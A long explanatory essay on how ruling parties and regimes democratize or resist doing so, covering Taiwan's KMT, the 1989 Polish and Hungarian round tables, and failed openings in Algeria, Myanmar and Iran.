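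The National Affairs Conference brought together 150 politicians, scholars and other citizens from June 28 to July 4, 1990. Many in the opposition suspected a trick, but the DPP took part. The conference, which could only advise, broadly agreed that the Temporary Provisions should end and that a body representing Taiwan's voters should revise the constitution. This agreement gave Lee backing from outside the KMT for a program that many in the party disliked.

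Lee Teng-hui had already made a concession to the conservatives in return for their cooperation. More than a hundred legislators petitioned him to keep Lee Huan as premier, but in May he nominated Hau, a retired general. The choice probably helped divide his rivals and gave the army's most powerful figure a stake in the government. It also lost him some goodwill. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-General's Role in Taiwan Sparks Protest* (1990) reported that thousands marched against military influence on the day of his inauguration. The same day, he pardoned 20 dissidents.

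### From the conference to the loss of power

In the first stage of Lee's two-stage program, in April 1991, the old Assembly abolished the Temporary Provisions and arranged for voters in Taiwan to elect its successor. It did not have to rewrite the rest of the constitution, which conservatives treasured as a link with the mainland. Taiwan's constitutional court had also ruled that the senior members must leave by the end of 1991, so they had little to gain by refusing. The president kept emergency powers, although the legislature now had to approve their use within ten days.

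The new Assembly was to make the larger changes. The KMT won three-quarters of the Assembly's seats in December 1991, enough to amend the constitution alone. A year later, voters elected the whole legislature. Hau left office in early 1993.

By then the KMT was divided over how to choose the president. Conservatives feared that a direct election would strengthen Lee and produce a "president of Taiwan" rather than of China. The party postponed the decision in 1992, and the Assembly approved direct elections in 1994. Its members also obtained new powers for themselves, including approval of judicial appointments.

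China tested missiles near Taiwan before the presidential election of March 1996, which seems to have helped Lee. He won with 54 percent of the vote. Lin and Hau, his rivals from 1990, ran together as independents and took about 15 percent.

The KMT lost the presidency in 2000 after another split. Soong, who had helped Lee defeat the conservatives, ran as an independent and won 37 percent of the vote. The KMT's candidate, Lien Chan, took 23 percent. The DPP's Chen Shui-bian won with 39 percent, and the KMT accepted the result.

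### Conceding from strength

Slater and Wong (2012) begin their theory with a difference between armies and parties. When a military government democratizes, it gives up office, but a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. They set out three conditions under which a party is most likely to do so:

- It has enough strength, usually from a capable state and a record of economic growth, to expect victory.
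- A shock shows that its power has passed its peak. The shock may be a poor election result, an economic crisis, broad protest or pressure from a foreign patron.
- Its top leaders decide that reform is the best way to stay in power.

Slater and Wong call the right moment for a ruling party to democratize a "bittersweet spot". An invented example shows why it might not last. Suppose a party values staying in power at 10, with or without democracy, and being overthrown at 0. It values losing a free election at 4 while it is still respected, but at only 1 once voters want revenge.

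| The party's position | Chance of surviving without reform | Chance of winning a free election | Value of holding on | Value of conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 98% | 90% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Just past its peak | 80% | 80% | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| In deep decline | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The party concedes only in the middle row of the table, between its peak and deep decline. At its peak it doesn't need to concede, and in deep decline it has too much to fear from voters.

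Slater and Wong (2022) add in *From Development to Democracy* that rulers must expect stability as well as victory before they concede democracy. Croissant (2023) explains in a review of the book that they treat an authoritarian regime's strength as necessary but not sufficient for this route. They count South Korea as an example despite the protests there, but Taiwan is the clearest. Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) quotes their claim that the KMT conceded because there was "no real threat to the party's political dominance".

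### How well does Taiwan fit?

Early in 1987, before the KMT's victories, Chou and Nathan predicted that the party would probably do well even without its special advantages, so its confidence was reasonable at the time. Chiang's own expectations are less certain, because the inside story of his decision was unknown.

The electoral shock is harder to identify. Slater and Wong write that the KMT's electoral dominance had begun to wane in the early 1980s, but Chou and Nathan report that the party generally kept about 70 percent of the vote from 1980 to 1985 and did so well in 1983 that the *tangwai* feared for its own future. The Liu murder and Chiang's health explain the first reforms more convincingly. A clear electoral warning came in December 1989, when the KMT won only 14 of 21 contests for magistrate and mayor. That was too late to influence Chiang but may have influenced Lee.

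Accounts that stress opposition pressure explain the timing better. Chiang had hoped to put off a full opposition party until after the 1986 elections, but the DPP's founders forced him to choose between arresting and tolerating them. Chin and Rector, in *Taiwan*, also cite a rise in social protests from 175 in 1983 to 1,172 in 1988, although the later figure partly reflects the greater freedom to protest after martial law ended. Chiang had started his task force before the DPP existed, so the party's founders sped up a reform already under way.

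Taiwan's diplomatic isolation gave foreign opinion unusual weight. Taiwan lost its United Nations seat in 1971 and American recognition in 1979. After that it depended on Congress to support arms sales, and the United States bought almost half its exports. In 1986 the House of Representatives urged Taiwan to legalize opposition parties. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, made the same request in Taipei that August. Chiang told an American newspaper publisher about his plans, which suggests that he cared about American opinion. But isolation alone did not bring reform, since the Kaohsiung arrests came less than a year after the United States broke off relations. Isolation made repression riskier, and the KMT was popular enough to reform fairly safely.

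Slater and Wong suggest their theory describes an exception to O'Donnell and Schmitter's rule that transitions begin with important divisions in the regime. The KMT was divided in 1986, but Chiang could overrule the hardliners without outside help. He talked to the opposition mainly to control the pace of reform. This counts against Przeworski's view that an opening starts when one faction seeks outside support.

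Przeworski's account fits the struggle of 1990 much better. Slater and Wong argue that reform has to suit a party's top leaders, not most of its members, but after Chiang died the leaders themselves were divided. The prospect of winning elections did not reconcile the conservatives to reform, because even if the KMT won under Lee, they could lose their influence and Taiwan's tie to China could weaken. Lee needed the students and the DPP to get his program past the conservatives. The KMT's strength still mattered, because it meant Lee could offer his own side a good chance of staying in government.

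The theory is also difficult to test outside Taiwan. Treisman's finding that most democratizations followed rulers' mistakes suggests that successful calculation of this kind is uncommon. According to another 2023 review of the book, its definitions of strength and weakness seem to shift from case to case. Croissant asks how anyone can know that Singapore's ruling party lacks confidence in future stability. If researchers infer confidence from the decision to concede, they repeat the mistake of identifying softliners by what they did later. Taiwan's long record of local elections offers a way around this problem, but few dictatorships have such a record.

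## Poland and Hungary: communist reformers and the round tables of 1989

Poland's communists could judge their popularity only from opinion polls, which many of their opponents refused to answer, while Taiwan's ruling party had decades of local election results. In April 1989 the Polish communists agreed to a partly free election that they expected to leave them in charge, but by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity, the trade union they had once banned. Hungary's communists opened talks nine days after the Polish vote. They conceded fully free elections and hoped to keep the presidency, but they lost both the elections and the presidency.

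### The end of the Soviet threat

Both regimes had depended on Soviet force. The Soviet army crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and Warsaw Pact armies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop its reforms. Moscow then claimed a right to defend communist rule anywhere in the bloc, a policy Western observers called the Brezhnev Doctrine. Many Poles feared an invasion in December 1981, when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law to break Solidarity, which had about ten million members.

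In terms of Przeworski's liberalization game, the doctrine made repression likely to succeed, because Soviet troops could finish a crackdown if local forces failed. It also led opponents to limit their demands. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gradually withdrew this backing. Elster (1996) treats the loss of the threat of Soviet intervention as a primary catalyst of the talks, alongside economic stagnation and the regimes' fading legitimacy (*The roundtable talks and the breakdown of communism*).

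Kennedy (2002) notes that important figures in the Polish talks of early 1989 admitted they could not tell how neighboring communist governments would react. Jaruzelski flew to Moscow that April to assure Gorbachev that socialism in Poland was safe, citing the party's guaranteed share of parliament and his own future presidency. He told Jacqueline Hayden, who interviewed the party's leaders for *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland*, that Gorbachev needed such assurances because Soviet conservatives were pressing him.

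The change in Soviet policy cannot by itself explain why Poland and Hungary negotiated, because it also applied to East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Bozóki (2000) points out in *The Roundtable Talks of 1989* that round tables met in those two countries only after revolutions had broken the old regimes. In Poland and Hungary, some of the rulers sought negotiating partners earlier.

### Jaruzelski against his own Central Committee

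Poland's government lost a referendum in November 1987 and then faced two waves of strikes, in spring and August 1988. The strikers were younger and more radical than Solidarity's old leaders. On August 31 the interior minister, General Czesław Kiszczak, met Solidarity's chairman, Lech Wałęsa, who helped end the August strikes as a sign of goodwill.

The strikes made Wałęsa more valuable to the softliners. Janusz Reykowski, a psychologist who negotiated for the party, told Hayden that Solidarity's leaders looked like seasoned politicians beside the new strike leaders. Public support for Solidarity's leaders was also low in late 1988, and some in the party wanted to deal with them before they lost their authority to less experienced people.

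The hardliners included much of the party's apparatus and the official trade unions, which stood to lose their monopoly. Alfred Miodowicz, who led those unions, debated Wałęsa on television on November 30, 1988, apparently without Jaruzelski's knowledge. About 20 million people watched. In a later poll, 64 percent thought Wałęsa had won and 1 percent chose Miodowicz. The debate gave the softliners more popular backing for legalizing Solidarity, which Miodowicz opposed. Supporters of legalization had outnumbered opponents by 12 percentage points in August, and the gap was 32 points after the debate.

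The party's Central Committee still resisted when it met in December and January. Jaruzelski, Kiszczak, Prime Minister Mieczysław Rakowski and the defense minister threatened to resign, and the committee gave way. Lech Kaczyński, a Solidarity negotiator and later Poland's president, saw three groups on the government side. One had lost the fight to stop the talks and hoped that Moscow would return to its old ways. Another, which controlled the army and the party machine, believed in a reformed system. A third thought the system was finished and wanted, as he put it, a boat to sail into the new one.

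### The terms of the Polish Round Table

The talks ran from February 6 to April 5, 1989, and the two sides settled the hardest questions privately at Magdalenka, a government villa outside Warsaw. Solidarity regained its legal status and in return agreed to take part in an election that could not give it a majority in the Sejm, the lower house.

| Institution | Terms | What most party leaders expected |
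|---|---|---|
| Sejm (460 seats) | 299 seats for the communist party and its allies, 161 (35 percent) open to independents | A safe majority until freer elections four years later |
| Senate (100 seats) | All seats open | A talking shop for the opposition, with a sizable party presence |
| President | Chosen by the two houses voting together | Jaruzelski, with power to dissolve parliament |

The party wanted a strong presidency, which Solidarity was reluctant to accept. In early March a young minister, Aleksander Kwaśniewski, improvised an offer of a freely elected Senate without consulting his fellow negotiators. Stanisław Ciosek, a member of the party's Politburo, told Hayden that it hardly mattered to him whether Solidarity won 51 or 98 percent of the new chamber.

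Ciosek and Kiszczak cared much more about the majority the Sejm would need to override the Senate. The party proposed three-fifths, or 276 votes, which its side could supply. Solidarity held out for two-thirds, or 307, and got it. The communists and their allies would therefore fall eight votes short if every member voted.

They were careless about the presidency. An internal party plan of September 1988 had specified that the president would always be a party member. At the talks, however, the negotiators worked from a draft by Piotr Winczorek, a member of an allied party, which left open how the president would be chosen.

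The communists also reserved only 173 of the 299 guaranteed seats for themselves. The rest went to the United Peasant Party, with 76, the Democratic Party, with 27, and three small Catholic groups. These allies had voted with the communists for decades, and few negotiators considered what would happen if they stopped. In March, the veteran dissident Jacek Kuroń observed that the coalition's majority did not give the communist party a majority of its own, because its partners were starting to act independently.

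### The election of June 1989

In the first round, on June 4, Solidarity won 160 of the 161 open Sejm seats and 92 Senate seats, according to the Institute of National Remembrance's *The elections of 4 June 1989*. After the runoff, it held all 161 of those Sejm seats and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. The remaining Senate seat went to a wealthy feed and fertilizer manufacturer from Piła, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Solidarity Wins 8 of 9 Seats Open to Opposition*.

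The regime was also humiliated in its own reserved seats, where 35 senior figures, including Rakowski, ran unopposed on a national list. Voters cast their ballots by crossing out names, and only two candidates won the required majority of valid votes. The rules provided no runoff for the list, so the authorities changed them before the second round to fill the other 33 seats. Solidarity accepted this, partly because its leaders feared that the regime would annul the election or use force.

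Rakowski recalled a poll from May in which 14 percent intended to vote for the communists and the Peasant Party, 40 percent intended to vote for Solidarity, and the rest had no opinion. He and his colleagues assumed that the undecided would vote for their side. If they had divided the undecided in the same proportions as the decided voters, they would have predicted about 26 percent for their side, close to the roughly 25 percent it received. In his talk for the SSRC, Przeworski recalled a reform communist assuring him just before the vote that the party would win more than half of the Senate.

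Poland's communist party expected rural voters to save it. Rural turnout had always been high, but partly because officials let one person vote for a whole family. Solidarity was relatively strongest in poor rural areas, where the Church supported it. It ran one candidate for each seat, while the party split its vote among several candidates, including 17 in one Senate contest.

Softliners had made these errors harder to correct. Because they did not trust the apparatus, they kept the main decisions within a group of about a dozen people. Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, told Hayden that anyone who raised the possibility of losing would have sounded like a hardliner trying to stop the talks.

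On paper, the 299 guaranteed votes were still enough to elect a president, since the two houses had 560 members in total. But some members of the allied parties began to talk of defecting. Jaruzelski won the presidency in July by a single vote, with help from Solidarity members who deliberately spoiled their ballots. Kiszczak then tried and failed to form a cabinet. In August the Peasant Party and the Democratic Party joined Solidarity, giving the new coalition 264 seats in the lower house, where a majority required 231. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Catholic editor who advised Solidarity, became prime minister.

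The allies' switch fits Przeworski's tipping diagram. Before the June election, a Peasant Party politician who left the communists would have lost his position and gained nothing. Afterward, Solidarity could offer him a share of government, and voters were likely to punish anyone who had stayed with the communists at the next election.

### Kaminski's calculation

*How Communism Could Have Been Saved* (Kaminski 1999) argues that Poland's communists chose nearly the worst possible voting rule, and shows that the single transferable vote (STV) would have been acceptable to both sides and much better for the party.

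Under the single transferable vote, voters rank individual candidates in a district with several seats. A candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. Votes beyond the quota, and the votes of eliminated candidates, pass to the voters' next choices. Suppose that 100,000 people vote in a four-seat district, which makes the quota 20,001, and that supporters of each side rank its candidates first. Solidarity, with 70,000 votes, would win three seats, and the regime, with 25,000, would win one. Under the majority rule that the communists chose, Solidarity would win all four.

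Applying this to the whole country gives a rough version of Kaminski's result.

| | Regime side | Solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | About 25% | About 70% |
| Open Sejm seats, actual result | 0 | 161 |
| Open Sejm seats under STV, rough estimate | 40 | 121 |
| All Sejm seats, actual result | 299 (65%) | 161 (35%) |
| All Sejm seats under STV, rough estimate | 339 (74%) | 121 (26%) |

In *The Tailor of Marrakech*, Taagepera and Kaminski (2025) estimate that the regime would have won 72 to 75 percent of Sejm seats under the single transferable vote, and conclude that it could have formed a cabinet. It would also have had the two-thirds majority needed to override the Senate. If the two allied parties had still defected, they and Solidarity would have held about 224 seats, seven short of a majority.

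Winning Senate seats would have been harder for the regime. Most provinces elected two senators, so under STV a candidate would have needed a third of the vote, more than the regime usually had. Jerzy Wiatr, a sociologist on the party's side, suggested giving each voter one vote and each province's two seats to the top two candidates. But Solidarity could have split its 70 percent between two candidates and still beaten a regime candidate with 25 percent. Larger districts would have helped the regime more. Stanisław Gebethner, an adviser at the talks, proposed 13 large constituencies with seats shared in proportion to votes, and Werblan estimated that a proportional system would have given the party about 30 senators.

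Kaminski attributes the mistake mainly to ignorance. He recalls that Polish experts refused to help the communists, and nobody at the talks proposed the single transferable vote (STV). The communists disliked ordinary party lists because these would have meant recognizing rival parties, and because they wanted to run popular television personalities as individuals. STV would have met both objections.

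Hayden's interviews weaken the excuse that the party leadership did not know the risks of majority voting in the Senate. Wiatr, Gebethner and Werblan all warned the leadership, and Werblan also wrote to Rakowski on March 17. Józef Czyrek, a Politburo member, told Gebethner that his plan was interesting but that the provincial party secretaries expected to win under majority rules. According to Werblan, Czyrek worried that the party might do so well that it would marginalize Solidarity.

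The calculation supports a narrower claim than the title of Kaminski's article. It assumes that people would have voted the same way under a different ballot, but they might not have. The seven-seat margin was also thin, because the small Catholic groups held 23 seats and might have defected too. At most, STV would probably have given the communists a cabinet for a few years, with a failing economy, little Soviet support and a free election ahead.

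### Hungary's opposition round table

Hungary's softliners started looking for outside allies before the regime opened up. In September 1987 opposition intellectuals met in the village of Lakitelek and founded the Hungarian Democratic Forum (MDF), a moderate nationalist movement. Several reform communists attended. Bayer recounts that Imre Pozsgay, head of the Patriotic People's Front, a communist front organization, then had the Front's daily newspaper publish the movement's proclamation. The founders did not invite the leaders of the more radical democratic opposition.

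In May 1988 a party conference removed János Kádár, who had led Hungary since 1956. His successor, Károly Grósz, wanted a limited opening and tried to get opposition groups to share responsibility for government. Imre Pozsgay went further, saying on the radio in January 1989 that 1956 had been a popular uprising, while the party had always called it a counterrevolution. Since Kádár had come to power by suppressing that uprising, Pozsgay was questioning the regime's right to rule.

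The opposition groups were small and feared that the party would negotiate with them one at a time, so speakers at a huge demonstration on March 15, 1989, called for unity. A week later eight organizations formed the Opposition Roundtable, and a ninth joined later. The Budapest Business Journal's *30 Years of Freedom* reports that the party tried several times to split the Roundtable. But on June 10 the party agreed to negotiate with it as a body.

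The opposition insisted on talking to the party rather than the cabinet, because the constitution still made the party the country's leading force. The opposition accepted one compromise, a "Third Side" made up of the party's satellite organizations. The talks opened on June 13. Bozóki counts 573 participants and finds that only about 10 percent had done anything even mildly oppositional before 1989.

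Three days later, about 250,000 people attended the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister during the 1956 revolution, whom Kádár's government had executed in 1958. Nagy's execution had been central to the regime's claim that it had saved Hungary from a counterrevolution. The ceremony showed the party's negotiators that the small opposition groups they faced had broad public support.

### Pozsgay's bid for the presidency

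Pozsgay was Hungary's best-known reformer, and the reform communists hoped to make him president by popular vote before the first free parliamentary election. The opposition parties had no equally famous candidate and little time to find one. Even if the communists lost parliament, a president with his own mandate could protect some of their influence.

According to the Budapest Business Journal's *The ‘Four Yeses’ Referendum and the Election of Árpád Göncz*, the smaller opposition parties preferred a weak president but also expected Pozsgay to win. In August József Antall of the MDF proposed a compromise. Parliament would choose a largely ceremonial president in future, but voters would choose the first president because no freely elected parliament existed yet.

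The agreement of September 18 followed this plan and provided for free parliamentary elections. Two liberal parties, the Alliance of Free Democrats and Fidesz, refused to sign. Blocking the agreement would have broken up the Opposition Roundtable. The two parties instead took the disputed points to the public, and within three weeks a petition for a referendum had more than 200,000 signatures.

Voters faced four questions in the referendum on November 26. Three concerned the communists' workplace branches, the party's property and its armed Workers' Militia. The fourth was whether to postpone the choice of president until after the parliamentary election. The campaign urged voters to answer yes to all four, which linked a technical question about timing to three popular measures against the party.

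About 95 percent of voters said yes to the first three questions, but only 50.1 percent backed postponing the presidential election, on a turnout of 58 percent, according to WordDisk's *1989 Hungarian referendum*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Opposition Boosted by Hungarian Vote* (1989) that postponement led by just under 7,000 votes with nearly all counted. If about 3,500 people had voted the other way, Hungary would have held a presidential election in January with Pozsgay as the favorite. The MDF won the parliamentary election in the spring of 1990, and the new parliament chose Árpád Göncz, a Free Democrat, as president.

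### What each opposition could offer

Solidarity could offer Polish reformers influence over strikers, which no Hungarian group could. It could also share the blame for unpopular economic reforms. Bozóki reports a common argument among Hungarians that Solidarity could accept a semi-free election because it was strong enough to bring crowds into the streets later and revise the deal. That strength also made Solidarity a dangerous partner, because it could teach millions of voters which names to cross out on the ballot.

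The Hungarian opposition had no organization comparable to Solidarity, so it had more reason to demand fully free elections at the start. The opposition's unity kept Pozsgay from making a separate bargain with the MDF during the early talks. By the time the opposition divided in September, the settlement already guaranteed a free parliamentary election, and the liberals could take their objections to voters.

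It is hard to know how much the Hungarians gained from coordination, because they began negotiating after Poland's election had shown how unpopular a communist party could be. Opposition victories in Hungarian by-elections that July gave further evidence. Poland's negotiators had no such evidence and had more reason to fear Moscow. The historian Timothy Garton Ash, whom Hermansson quotes, called both transitions "refolutions", mixtures of reform and revolution, with more pressure from below in Poland and more initiative from above in Hungary.

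### Bargains or retreats

The Polish agreement was a real bargain when the two sides signed it. Solidarity accepted a parliament it could not control, and the party accepted a legal opposition, believing it would continue to govern. Hayden tests the agreement against two theories. Colomer expects reformers to plan several steps ahead, while Przeworski expects them to seek a broader dictatorship and lose control by mistake.

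Her evidence on legalizing Solidarity is mixed. Rakowski expected it to remain only a trade union, but Ciosek said that everyone knew the party's sole rule was ending. The evidence on the voting rules clearly favors Przeworski. Most of her interviews date from 1999 and 2000, when former communists had good reason to present themselves as farsighted democrats, so their admissions of error are more persuasive than their claims of foresight. Kwaśniewski, by then president of a democratic Poland, insisted that he had meant to start the country on a path to democracy, but he conceded that the party would never have allowed a freely elected Senate if it had foreseen the result.

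After the June election, the communists gave up more power than they had agreed to, though Solidarity honored parts of the bargain by helping to elect Jaruzelski president and leaving Kiszczak in charge of the interior ministry. Kennedy describes critics who thought the whole compromise unnecessary because a more patient opposition could have waited for the system to collapse. That is easier to argue knowing that the regimes in Prague and East Berlin fell that autumn than it was on the day Poles voted, when the Chinese army was killing protesters in Beijing.

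Hungary's communists were retreating from the start of the formal talks. Bozóki writes that the opposition had to compromise on how to reach democracy but never on democracy itself. The reformers' main gain in return was an early presidential election. They took a risk similar to Roh Tae-woo's in South Korea by accepting a free vote that a former insider had a good chance of winning. Roh won because his opponents were divided, but the opponents of Pozsgay, the Hungarian reformers' candidate, prevented the early election from taking place.

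## Openings and splits that did not lead to democracy

Most countries that left dictatorship around the same time as Poland and Hungary did not become well-functioning democracies. Carothers (2002), in *The End of the Transition Paradigm*, looked at nearly 100 countries that Western officials called "transitional" and judged that probably fewer than 20 were clearly succeeding or still making progress. He named 16, including Brazil, Chile, South Korea, Taiwan, Poland and Hungary.

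A few of the countries that had not become democracies, such as Belarus and Uzbekistan, were firmly under dictatorship again. Most were in what Carothers called a gray zone, where he saw two common patterns. Under "feckless pluralism", rival parties take turns in office but voters regard all of them as corrupt and ineffective. Under "dominant-power politics", one group keeps winning because it uses the state's money, jobs, media and police as its own. He put Algeria and Iran in this group.

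Carothers mainly criticized aid officials for assuming that a split between hardliners and softliners would lead to a breakthrough election and then to a settled democracy. They also expected elections to deepen democracy over time, paid little attention to a country's wealth and history, and took a working state for granted. The US Agency for International Development was still describing the war-torn Democratic Republic of Congo as a country in transition to a democratic, free-market society.

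In reply, O'Donnell (2002), in *Debating the Transition Paradigm*, argued that the academic literature was subtler than the version aid officials used, according to the summary in Carothers (2002), *Forum on The End of the Transition Paradigm*. This is fair, since O'Donnell and Schmitter had said from the start that a transition could end in another dictatorship. The political scientist Ghia Nodia defended the paradigm as a way of measuring how far a country is from democracy, which he considered the only desirable goal. Two practitioners, Kenneth Wollack and Gerald Hyman, defended the aid programs.

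Carothers also argued that in Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico an organized opposition, rather than softliners, had pushed for change over successive elections. This is only partly right for Taiwan, because Chiang Ching-kuo set up his reform task force before the opposition had formed a party.

Carothers did not count how many of the countries had divided rulers, which we would need to know to test the softliner theory. Suppose, hypothetically, that rulers split in all 20 successes and in 40 of the 80 other countries. Splits would then look necessary for democracy, but only a third of them would have led to it.

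### How hybrid regimes last

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way call a hybrid regime competitive authoritarian if its elections are real contests but government abuses make them unfair. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), they counted 33 such regimes in 1995, more than the number of full democracies in the developing and post-communist world. In *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020), they followed 35 regimes that had been competitive authoritarian in the early 1990s.

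| Path from 1990 to 2019 | Number of regimes |
|---|---|
| Became a democracy and remained one | 15 |
| Became a democracy, then slid back | 6 |
| Became fully authoritarian | 4 |
| Stayed competitive authoritarian throughout | 10 |

This is a better record than Carothers found, perhaps because all of these countries already held contested elections. But new cases replaced the ones that democratized, and the total in 2019 was 32. One of the 32 was Hungary, which Carothers had counted among the leading successes. From 2010, Viktor Orbán's government packed the constitutional court, redrew electoral districts and brought much of the private press under its influence.

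Hybrid regimes spread in the 1990s because Western governments made outright dictatorship too hard to sustain in all but a handful of states. That pressure has since weakened, and Cambodia's ruler, with Chinese support, banned the main opposition party, but few others did the same. Levitsky and Way argue that this is partly because no rival model has replaced elections as the accepted way to gain office, and partly because many rulers are too weak to do without them. They call the second condition "pluralism by default". In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, for example, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down the president. Twenty-one of the 32 regimes were in Africa, which has the world's weakest states.

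A well-run hybrid regime is close to what softliners usually want, and it resembles the broadened dictatorship in Przeworski's liberalization game. The role of Western pressure, however, is a problem for the softliner theory. If foreign aid and trade depended on holding elections, a united leadership could decide to hold them without any faction needing allies at home.

### Algeria: an election the army cancelled

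The National Liberation Front (FLN) had ruled Algeria as a one-party state since independence from France in 1962, and the army had the final say over who led the country. In October 1988, after a fall in oil prices had brought shortages and austerity, young people rioted in Algiers and other cities. Soldiers fired on the crowds, killing at least 150 people and probably several hundred.

In February 1989, President Chadli Bendjedid responded to the riots with a new constitution that allowed other parties. He and Mouloud Hamrouche, prime minister from that September, were the softliners. They wanted market reforms that the FLN's old guard opposed, and party competition was a way to weaken the old guard. This dispute over economic policy had begun before the riots.

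The main beneficiary was the Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), which won local elections in June 1990. The FLN then drew the parliamentary districts to favor its rural strongholds. When the FIS called a general strike in protest, the army imposed a state of siege, Hamrouche lost his job, and soldiers arrested the party's two main leaders. The FIS took part in the election anyway. These were the results of the first round, on December 26, 1991, for a parliament of 430 seats:

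| Party | Share of valid votes | Seats won outright |
|---|---|---|
| FIS | 47% | 188 |
| FLN | 23% | 15 |
| Socialist Forces Front (FFS) | 7% | 25 |

The rulers had made the same kind of mistake as Poland's communists by keeping a majority system that worked against them. Under strict proportional representation, the FIS would have won a little over 200 seats and needed a partner to govern. Instead, it needed only 28 more seats in the second round for a majority.

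Before that round could take place, senior officers led by the defense minister, Khaled Nezzar, pressed Chadli to resign, which he did on January 11, 1992. The next day the authorities cancelled the election. They replaced the president with a five-man council and banned the FIS in March. Common estimates of deaths in the civil war that followed range from 100,000 to 200,000.

The generals had popular allies too. The main trade union confederation and several secular groups had asked them to stop the vote. But the FFS, which was also secular, led a huge march in Algiers urging people to vote in the second round.

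The army's defenders argued that the FIS would never have held another free election. Ali Belhadj, one of its jailed leaders, had called democracy un-Islamic, though other leaders were more conciliatory. The American diplomat Edward Djerejian voiced the general worry that year when he warned against "one person, one vote, one time". Nobody can know what the FIS would have done, but the party had no convincing way to restrain its radicals.

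In 2019 mass protests forced another Algerian president from office. In *When Do Mass Protests Topple Autocrats?*, Carothers and Carrier (2026) class this as a change of leader that left the military establishment in control.

### Myanmar: a guarantee the army wrote for itself

Myanmar's generals, unlike Algeria's, wrote themselves constitutional protection against a hostile parliament before they allowed an election. The 2008 constitution let the commander-in-chief appoint a quarter of parliament, 166 of its 664 members, and choose the ministers of defense, home affairs and border affairs. Major amendments needed more than 75 percent of the votes, so even if all 498 elected members agreed, they still needed the vote of at least one officer.

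The two houses, voting together, also chose the president. For a majority, a party without the army's support needed 333 elected seats, or two-thirds of all elected seats, while a party allied with the army needed only 167.

In Myanmar, the army's party won the 2010 election. The main opposition party, Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD), boycotted it. President Thein Sein, a retired general, then released political prisoners, relaxed censorship and met Suu Kyi. In 2012 the NLD entered parliament through by-elections. The softliners gained relief from Western sanctions and became less dependent on China, while the army kept its veto.

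Shwe Mann, a former general who led both the lower house and the ruling party, was the clearest case of a regime politician seeking an ally outside the regime. He cultivated Suu Kyi and showed some interest in amending the constitution. One night in August 2015, security forces surrounded the party's headquarters, and his rivals removed him as party leader.

The NLD won the election that November by a landslide, and the army let it take office. The constitution barred Suu Kyi from the presidency because her sons were foreign citizens, so her party created the post of state counsellor for her. Early in 2020 the party proposed reducing the army's share of parliamentary seats in stages, but the officers in parliament blocked the plan.

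In November 2020 the NLD won 396 seats and the army's party 33. Even with the 166 appointed officers, the army's side had only 199 of the 333 votes it needed to choose the president. The army alleged fraud, which the election commission rejected, and seized power on February 1, 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, may also have had a personal motive, because he would have reached the compulsory retirement age of 65 that July, based on the birth date in *Profile* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency.

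Myanmar's security forces killed well over 5,000 protesters, according to Carothers and Carrier, and opponents took up arms. About 100,000 people have been killed in the civil war, according to Reuters' *Myanmar’s Min Aung Hlaing criticises ASEAN, sets out government agenda* (2026).

The army has since rebuilt a version of the old system. An army-backed party won a widely criticized election held in stages around the turn of 2026, and Min Aung Hlaing became president on April 10. In a speech reported by AP (2026), he promised elections in 2027 for the 102 townships where fighting had prevented voting. He also said that conscription would continue and that his government had held talks with 13 ethnic armed groups.

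By August the military had regained ground, and AsiaOne's *Myanmar civil war nears a rare opening for talks* (2026) described growing regional pressure for negotiations. In November two of the older ethnic armed organizations, the Karen National Union and the Karenni National Progressive Party, refused to negotiate without their allies, according to DVB's *KNU and KNPP reject separate peace talks* (2026). DVB's *Myanmar regime excluded from 49th ASEAN Summit* (2026) reported that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations again kept the government out of its summit that month. The talks are about ending the war and so far do not amount to a bargain over free elections.

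### Iran: a split over war

Iran elects a president and a parliament, but clerical bodies vet the candidates, and an unelected supreme leader commands the armed forces. Mass protests against the regime began in December 2025, and security forces crushed them in January. Carothers and Carrier estimate that well over 5,000 protesters were killed, and possibly as many as 30,000. They describe the protests as relatively spontaneous and leaderless, so an official who wanted to bargain would have had trouble finding anyone who could negotiate for the protesters.

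On February 28 a US-Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strike also injured his son Mojtaba, who succeeded him. *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) reports that as of early December Mojtaba had not appeared in public and was communicating through written messages and deputies.

The factions that then emerged publicly disagreed about how to end the war. AP's *United at the front, divided at home* (2026) describes two camps. Hardliners from the Paydari ("steadfastness") movement, including Saeed Jalili, rejected negotiations with Washington and wanted stricter religious and social controls. President Masoud Pezeshkian and the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, wanted to turn military pressure into a deal. They feared economic collapse and thought the state should be more flexible about social change. Ynet's *Conservatives vs. conservatives* (2026), relaying New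 York Times reporting, places this split within the conservative camp.

At first Iran's institutions backed the pragmatists. In April the Supreme National Security Council approved a ceasefire by 12 votes to one, with senior Revolutionary Guards officers in favor and Jalili against. In June, after a further accord, Ghalibaf met the US vice president in Switzerland. An AFP report published by eNCA that month, *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026), quoted analysts who thought the opponents of the talks were too weak to block them. The head of the Guards' foreign operations praised the negotiators on television.

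The agreement soon broke down, and the two countries resumed strikes. In August Mojtaba Khamenei put Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, in charge of the Security Council. Azizi interprets the appointment as the rise of hardliners closer to the new leader. On November 30 Rezaei said the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until the United States accepted seven conditions, including an end to its naval blockade.

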